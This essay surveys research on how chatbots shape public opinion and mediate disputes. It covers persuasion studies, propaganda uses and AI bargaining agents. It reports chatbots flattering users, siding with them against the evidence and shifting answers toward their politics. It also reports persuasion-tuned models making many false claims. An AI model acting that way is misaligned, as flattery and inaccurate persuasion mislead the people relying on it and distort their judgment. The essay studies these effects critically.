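Matthews groups chatbots with network television. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and X users argued about whether she had been trying to run him over. Some asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answered that she had not and that the shooting was not justified, though many conservatives in the discussion wanted to hear the opposite. According to Matthews, other companies' chatbots give similar answers. The companies train their models on much the same text, and a chatbot responds to all users in nearly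 the same way until they give it some context.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 2026) that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that chatbots move it back. A company that sells expert-level help has commercial and legal reasons to avoid false answers. A chatbot can also explain the evidence politely and address a person's particular doubts, while human experts often seem condescending. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and admits that it rests mainly on personal experience with chatbots.

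Williams also warns that experts are sometimes wrong, so the public could lose something by hearing only their view. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, similarly worry that these models could make people write and reason more alike.

Chatbots are not yet very reliable experts, at least on elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, as did almost 52 percent of Grok's election answers.

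### A test on imaginary users

In March 2026 the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure which way chatbots push people in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

As a critic at UnHerd explains, Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, so no voters took part in the conversations. He told half of the simulated users what to believe, based on the survey, and gave the other half no such instructions. They then discussed politics with each chatbot. He calculated a user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average of the user's first opinion (80 percent) and the chatbot's response (20 percent).

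Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, a chatbot always answers at −2, and a user's new opinion is 80% their old one and 20% the chatbot's answer. A user who starts at −9 ends at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × (−2) = −7.6, and one who starts at 9 ends at 6.8. The gap between them shrinks from 18 to 14.4. It would shrink by a fifth whatever the chatbot answered, as long as both users got the same answer. The formula assumes that people move toward the chatbot's answer, and the test can only show what chatbots tell them.

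That finding is still useful, because a chatbot that agreed with each user would have left the gap at 18. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok pulled conversations toward the center-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled them about equally far toward the center-left. All four moved hardliners on both sides toward the middle, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. They also almost never agreed that vaccines cause autism or that elections had been rigged, claims that are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

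The 20 percent weight has little support. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in which chatbots were told to persuade people, and UnHerd's critic points out that even this study doesn't show a general shift of that size. The scale may also make users look more extreme than they were. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow written after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, reports that the survey questions were chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position.

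Another test with simulated users seems to contradict his. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played partisans who never stated their ideology but let it show as they talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. In 60 to 90 percent of the conversations, the chatbot moved toward the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user's politics.

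Both results could be right. If the chatbot in the example moves from −2 to 3 when it talks to the user at 9, it has pandered, but its answer is still well to that user's left. In that case, pandering weakens the pull toward the center but doesn't reverse it. The news sources it recommends may matter more, since a user who follows them will read partisan articles long after the conversation ends.

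### Conversations with real people

The best evidence that chatbots can change people's minds began with a 2024 study of conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, responding to the evidence each person had given. After three rounds of conversation, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later.

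Chatbots seem to reduce conspiracy beliefs more through their arguments than through any special trust in machines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that these dialogues also work when people think they are talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI.

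But a chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief might also talk them into one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was told to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In one of the experiments, a little over a third of the effect remained a month later.

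Personalization and model size, two things that people fear about AI persuasion, mattered less than expected. Telling the model about the person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Instructions and extra training increased persuasion more. The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, and models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

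Many of the extra claims were false. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, opinion shifted by 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. A persuader that needs a lot of material quickly apparently runs out of true things to say. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. A model told to make things up did no better than one told to use real information, so a campaign that could identify its false claims might be able to drop them without losing much persuasive power.

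Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, found similar effects in real election campaigns. More than 5,800 people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates for president or prime minister. The conversations changed their preferences more than television-style advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted over a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

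In these experiments, people moved toward whatever position the chatbot's operator chose, which doesn't show that chatbots bring opinion together. Two parties with equally good chatbots could pull their own voters further apart. The model that writes the replies can also be small. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model small enough to run on a laptop drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made the small model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so the method still depended on a large company.

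The participants were also paid and, in the election study, knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Few voters would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about housing policy with a chatbot. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that people looking for information learn about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine.

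### Taking the user's side

Matthews says his main reason for doubting his theory is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy in personal advice rather than politics. Across 11 models, chatbots approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

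In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half used a chatbot about as flattering as leading commercial models, and half used one that was more willing to disagree. The first group ended up about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the study, people also trusted the flattering chatbots more and were keener to use them again. This is a problem for Williams's argument, because a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to flatter them as well as a reason to be accurate.

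The experiment measured people's intentions, not whether they apologized. It also compared one chatbot with another, and people who would otherwise have complained to a loyal friend might have heard the same thing from the friend. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are no longer among the newest.

Still, the study identifies a way chatbots could make people agree more about facts but get along worse. Two sisters who ask the same chatbot how vaccines work will get much the same answer, but if they ask who was to blame for an argument between them, it may tell each that the other was.

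### Whose chatbot?

People can also choose a chatbot that shares their politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including two from conservative social media companies. Arya, from the site Gab, landed at the far right of both quizzes and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, but it often contradicted itself when asked the same question again. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's company Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but still scored as left-leaning, probably because it runs on another company's AI system. Quizzes are a crude test, since users rarely ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a list of statements. Still, the results suggest that companies can make a partisan chatbot, though not easily.

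Mainstream chatbots don't all behave alike either. In a Washington Post test, reprinted in Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*, the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time. This matters for convergence because voters who distrust a chatbot may ignore it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting Americans' mistakes about economics when they believed it was politically biased.

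An owner can change a chatbot's answers quickly. In July 2025 a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day, the new version named low birth rates. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, objects that Williams's argument only replaces the old media owners with AI companies, which have even less interest in challenging the powerful.

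The more a chatbot makes people agree, the more its owner's choices matter. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, thinks the worst case is that everyone relies on models that one or a few companies control. Competition would reduce that danger but also give people more chances to pick a chatbot that agrees with them. Hall, a researcher quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, sees the same problem with letting users choose an AI that represents their values.

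### Propaganda by machine

Governments already use language models to write propaganda. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down accounts behind five covert campaigns, which it traced to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The campaigns had used its models to write comments, translate articles and invent online personas. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but outside researchers have also found it easier to document AI propaganda than to find people it persuaded.

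Researchers at Clemson University reported in 2025 that DCWeekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, began using OpenAI's models in September 2023 to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published many more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones. That autumn it also ran a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. By December, senators debating aid to Ukraine were mentioning yachts. However, the story began with a YouTube video and might have spread just as far without AI.

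Propagandists may also reach people through chatbots. A network of websites called Pravda has published millions of pro-Russian articles. In 2025 the rating company NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about particular false stories from the network and found that they repeated them about a third of the time. A later study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* put the share at only about 5 percent, and found that chatbots tended to cite the network when reliable outlets had published little on a subject. In the test The Star describes, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT in 35 percent of their answers about foreign policy. RT publishes true stories too, but a reader who sees only the chatbot's summary may not notice the source.

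*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people read little political news and their opinions are hard to change for long. People who seek out opposing arguments may be an exception. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In a draft paper, they claimed that these comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's users were furious when they found out, so the researchers never published the paper.

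Warning labels probably won't help much. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no clear difference in persuasiveness between labeled and unlabeled political messages, although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

### Agreeing on an enemy

A public that agrees is not necessarily friendlier to anyone. On August 4, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson announced on television that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin for the second time in three days. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Television networks that relied on officials had little evidence to contradict him, and on August 7 the House voted 416 to 0, and the Senate 88 to 2, to let him use force. Radio in Nazi Germany also pulled public opinion together.

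Public opinion might also converge within each country, but on different views. If American and Chinese chatbots gave different accounts of who started a naval clash, each public could become more united and more willing to fight. DeepSeek pushed in the same direction as GPT in Burn-Murdoch's test, but the questions came from an American survey. Chinese rules forbid AI services from undermining national unity, so questions about Taiwan would probably produce a different result.

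Researchers have recently begun to test whether chatbots can reduce partisan hostility. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,200 Democrats, excluding the most moderate. Some spent five minutes discussing environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. The others debated with a chatbot whether cats are better than dogs. Talking to the imaginary Republican reduced animosity toward the other party. But the conversations differed in subject as well as in partner, so a civil conversation about the environment with a chatbot that wasn't playing a Republican might also have reduced animosity.

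In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot surprised people by disagreeing with them while speaking as a member of their own party, or agreeing with them while speaking as a member of the other. This could correct the belief that everyone on the other side thinks alike. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared a chatbot that tried to win a debate with one that looked for common ground, and found that the conversation's effect on people's attitudes toward the other group depended on the format.

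It is easy to like a polite chatbot, so Democrats who feel warmer toward Republicans after talking to a chatbot that imitates one might feel colder again after meeting a real Republican who is angry with them. These researchers also designed their chatbots to challenge partisans, whereas someone at home can ask a chatbot for ten reasons to despise the other party.

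## Can AI help people and states reach agreements?

AI can help people write messages to each other, as when Gmail offers three ready-made replies to a friend's email. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computer system changes, adds to or generates messages on someone's behalf, to help that person achieve a goal. The definition excludes assistants such as Siri, which represent nobody, and software that ranks posts in a news feed. The AI may do as little as fix a typo or as much as hold the whole conversation. It can also help the recipient, for example by translating a message.

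In early studies, people blamed their partner less for a conversation that went badly if an AI had been suggesting replies. But people who read a mixture of Airbnb profiles trusted hosts less when they suspected that AI had written the profile. An AI go-between might take some of the blame for a quarrel, or it might make each side doubt that the other means what it writes.

### The cost of making a deal

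Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, repeat a suggestion by Allan Dafoe and colleagues that machine translation could help countries find common ground by allowing richer communication between them. They also mention methods that would reward people for sharing information truthfully, and new languages for writing contracts that commit the parties. They say researchers have not explored these uses in depth, and they describe more ways AI could make conflict worse.

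Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes a much larger claim in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Suppose a delivery driver would save $5 by taking a truck down a residential street, and each of the 20 households there would put up with the fumes for 10 cents. The driver could pay them $2 in total and still come out $3 ahead. But finding the households, haggling with them and paying them would cost far more than $3. Because of these expenses, which economists call transaction costs, either the driver uses the street without paying or the council bans all trucks.

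Krier thinks AI agents could do the haggling almost instantly and for almost nothing. An agent for a family with an asthmatic child, for example, would ask for a higher price, and the truck's agent would work out whether to pay or take another route.

Krier acknowledges that one resident might demand an absurd price to let a new building go up, so he proposes that neighbors form a club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer. Krier says residents would not gain by inflating their figures, because everyone gets the same price and an inflated figure could prevent the deal. But if one resident's figure sets the price, that resident can still gain by raising it a little. Bargaining also depends on who holds the rights at the start, which determines whether the trucking company pays households for permission to pollute or they pay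 it to stay away. Krier leaves that choice to law and democratic politics. He also says that a court has to make the company pay what its agent promised.

Krier suggests the same methods might one day help with disputes between states. But no court can reliably make a powerful state pay. Transaction costs are also a less likely explanation for war than for traffic, because a negotiating team costs almost nothing compared with an army. Lower transaction costs should matter most where many parties each have a little at stake.

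Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious about the gains. They expect AI agents to make searching, bargaining and contracting take much less time and money. An agent could start negotiating for a summer rental a year and a half early and keep many negotiations going at once. But if AI can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant, employers will get too many applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. A website may also supply its own agent and use it to steer customers toward its own products. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate differences in price between sellers, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall.

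### Politer arguments

The first large experiments tested AI on political disagreements. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, paired people to discuss American gun laws online. In randomly chosen pairs, an AI occasionally offered one person three rewordings of a message before they sent it. They could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. The rewordings were more polite and acknowledged what the other person had said. Partners of people who got this help rated the conversation more highly and were more willing to respect their opponents' views, though opinions about guns did not systematically change.

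In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts a statement for a whole group. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members write their opinions, one language model drafts possible statements, and a second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each one. The members criticize the best draft, and the system revises it.

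According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the study involved 5,734 UK residents, and the AI's statements scored higher than human mediators' for clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements, where 50 would mean no preference. The lead was modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The groups became less divided, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions.

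Endorsing a group statement is also easier than changing one's mind. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" can mean claims that people accept for a conversation without deeply believing them. Some critics doubt that a discussion should aim at consensus at all. One of them, Volpe, says Habermas himself did not think it should.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI was going to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. Participants also have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that would deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who never hear the other side's arguments have little reason to feel differently about that side.

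In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI on disputes rather than political discussion. They gave each pair of disputants a human mediator, an AI mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the humans did, and it more often suggested trade-offs, in which each side gives up something it cares about less. There was weaker evidence that the AI also helped people find better deals where such trade-offs were possible. The human mediators were novices here too, so the experiment doesn't show how AI would compare with an experienced diplomat.

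### Who stays in the room

The researchers in those experiments decided who talked to whom, but Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) let people choose in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. They recruited 711 Americans for 80 sessions. In each session, groups of three or four discussed a controversial topic for four three-minute rounds, and people could switch groups after every round.

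In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's own opinion and was told to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In others, it also considered the rest of the group's opinions and looked for common ground. The researchers measured segregation by how closely opinions within a group were correlated, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation fell by 0.135 when the suggestions took the group's opinions into account, and hardly changed without AI. Suggestions based only on the user's opinion made no clear difference, but on another measure they pushed the groups further apart.

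Unlike Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's simulated result, this one comes from real people's choices. The groups became more mixed because people spent time with others who disagreed with them; only about 6 percent of participants changed their opinions during a session. In a follow-up, a written reminder to acknowledge others and look for common ground, without suggested messages, had no detectable effect on segregation.

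However, AI wrote 37 percent of the messages in the sessions where segregation fell, and people sent nearly all of them unchanged. They may have warmed to the AI's phrasing as much as to each other. The sessions also lasted only about half an hour. Outside an experiment, companies choose what kind of assistant to offer, and people tend to prefer chatbots that take their side.

### Talking to the other player

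Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether talking helps when the other party is an AI. The study suggests how people might treat an AI negotiator, although it falls outside Hancock and colleagues' definition of AI-mediated communication because the chatbot represented nobody. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Two cooperators got 30 points each, and two cheaters got 17 each. Someone who cheated a cooperator got 37, and the cooperator got nothing. Each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and everyone played seven of these repeated games.

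Of the 234 participants, 126 could chat with GPT-5.2, either before each game or before every round. Another 54 played against it without chatting, and the remaining 54 chatted and played with one another. Against the AI, participants cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat, 84 percent with a chat before each game and 85 percent with a chat before every round.

When players could chat before every round, both cooperated in 83.2 percent of rounds if one was the AI, compared with 69.0 percent in human pairs. But the human pairs had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120 and played in a different university's laboratory. The AI also raised the joint figure by almost always opening with cooperation. The participants' own cooperation was only about 8 percentage points higher with the AI than with a person, and in the last three games the gap could have been due to chance. So people who can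 talk to an AI seem to cooperate with it at least as much as with other people. Several earlier experiments, by contrast, found that people cooperate less when they know they are playing a machine.

Non-binding chat works in this game because players earn more points by cooperating once both expect it, so the chat only has to persuade each player that the other will cooperate. A game lasts five rounds on average, so two cooperators can expect 150 points each. A player who cheats in the first round, and whose partner then cheats for the rest of the game, can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. Participants almost always kept promises to cooperate, but they carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

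### A broken bicycle

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained on both sides. The company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each $100, and let their agents trade for a week without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

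Anthropic ran three more versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, while Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

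People did not notice when they had the worse agent. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A company ran this pilot with its own staff and small sums, but it assigned the models at random, so the price gap is good evidence that the choice of model affected prices.

### Peace talks

Mediators in real conflicts have used AI largely to consult more people than they could meet. Since 2020 the United Nations has held "digital dialogues" on a platform called Remesh. Participants type answers to a question and vote on some of the other answers, and software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. According to the Finnish peacemaking organization CMI (2026), the UN has adapted the platform for more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan, Libya and Yemen. Up to 1,000 people can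 take part at once in their own languages and dialects.

The UN envoy Stephanie Williams held such dialogues in Libya during ceasefire negotiations. ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025) reports her view that AI summaries of people's positions helped pressure politicians to acknowledge public opinion. The warring sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020. Libyan delegates then agreed to hold elections in December 2021, but these never took place, even though politicians knew the public wanted them.

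Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peace activists (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate dialogues and then a joint one. One method ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, so that a larger group could not outvote a smaller one. A statement with 95 percent support on one side and 40 percent on the other would rank below one with 70 and 65 percent. GPT-4 rewrote the best statements more clearly, experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again.

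The final list included five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84 percent support on every side. Reaching this agreement at such a time was an achievement, but the participants already worked for peace, and none of them could order a ceasefire. Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study, not research.

AI also helps people prepare for negotiations. The Living Library's *Supporting peace negotiations in the Yemen war through machine learning* summarizes a study that used transcripts of the Yemen talks to build tools that help mediators find information and analyze the conflict. The UN's political department trains its officers to use AI for conflict analysis and briefings, according to its presentation *Digital Dialogues*.

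Negotiators also use AI to help their own side. On November 27, the Russian outlet RBC (2026) reported that Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of President Putin, had said AI could draft a diplomatic agreement and help it reflect Russia's position more precisely. He also urged people to check AI's answers and keep humans in control. Another Russian outlet, APN (2026), noted that he had recently described conversations about Russia with Grok, an American company's chatbot. If both sides prepare this way, each may arrive with better arguments for its own demands, which may not bring them closer to agreement.

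### Back to the disputed territory

In the simplest version of Fearon's model, A will accept any share of the territory above 50, and B will concede up to 70. Suppose neither knows the other's limit, and each privately reports its own to an AI mediator, which proposes the midpoint between the two. If both are honest, it proposes 60 without revealing either limit. But A can raise the proposal to 67.5 by claiming to need 65. If B also exaggerates by saying it will concede only 55, the mediator will find no possible deal, although one existed.

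A better formula can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller keep their limits secret and can't be sure a deal is possible, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee every deal that would benefit both. The theorem applies to AI and human mediators alike. AI can still help people who miss a deal because they are angry or have overlooked a trade, as in Hale and Gratch's experiment.

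Better translation probably matters less between governments, which already employ good interpreters, than between members of the public, who usually have none.

Verification is a more promising use of AI. Japan could not prove its strength to Russia before the war of 1904 without exposing its plans. In principle, two governments could let an AI system examine their secret records, report only whether a claim was true, and then erase everything it had read. Both would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system or forged the records. Checking whether each side is keeping an existing agreement should be easier. Nicola Williams's *How AI Is Changing War and Peace* (2026) lists ceasefire monitoring among the ways AI can support peace, but someone still has to punish a side that breaks the ceasefire.

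AI could make bluffing easier. A long, careful proposal used to be some evidence that a government had worked on it and meant it. If a model can write one in minutes, the other side can learn as little from it as an employer can from an AI-written cover letter.

Commitment problems are even harder to solve. Clarke and Whittlestone mention assurance contracts for nuclear disarmament, in which each state's promise takes effect only if the others promise too. These contracts would remove the fear of being the only one to sign, but not the temptation to rebuild the weapons later. Software can release money from a neutral bank when a condition is met, but it can't make an army leave a province. Krier accepts that a similar problem exists within countries, where rulers can break their promises because nobody has power over them. He hopes that public records and automated audits would give rulers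 more to lose if they break their promises.

AI may even create new commitment problems. Clarke and Whittlestone warn that it could increase the advantage of striking first by helping a state find hidden missile sites or disable an enemy's command systems. They add that automated systems might start shooting by mistake, and that faster decisions leave people less time to notice errors. Leaders were already short of time in July 1914, when they communicated by telegram.

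Unequal agents mainly make deals less fair. If A's agent is much better than B's, A may get 69 instead of 60, but B will still prefer that to war. Peace is at risk if B later learns of the mismatch and backs out of the deal, or refuses to negotiate because it expects to be outwitted.

Easier bargaining also helps people who want to cooperate at someone else's expense. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly uniting to demand payment from a polluting factory, but the agents of rival factories could unite just as quickly to raise prices. They might not even need to talk. In simulations published in 2020 by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. States can also make deals at another country's expense. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland between them, and within a month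 both had invaded it.
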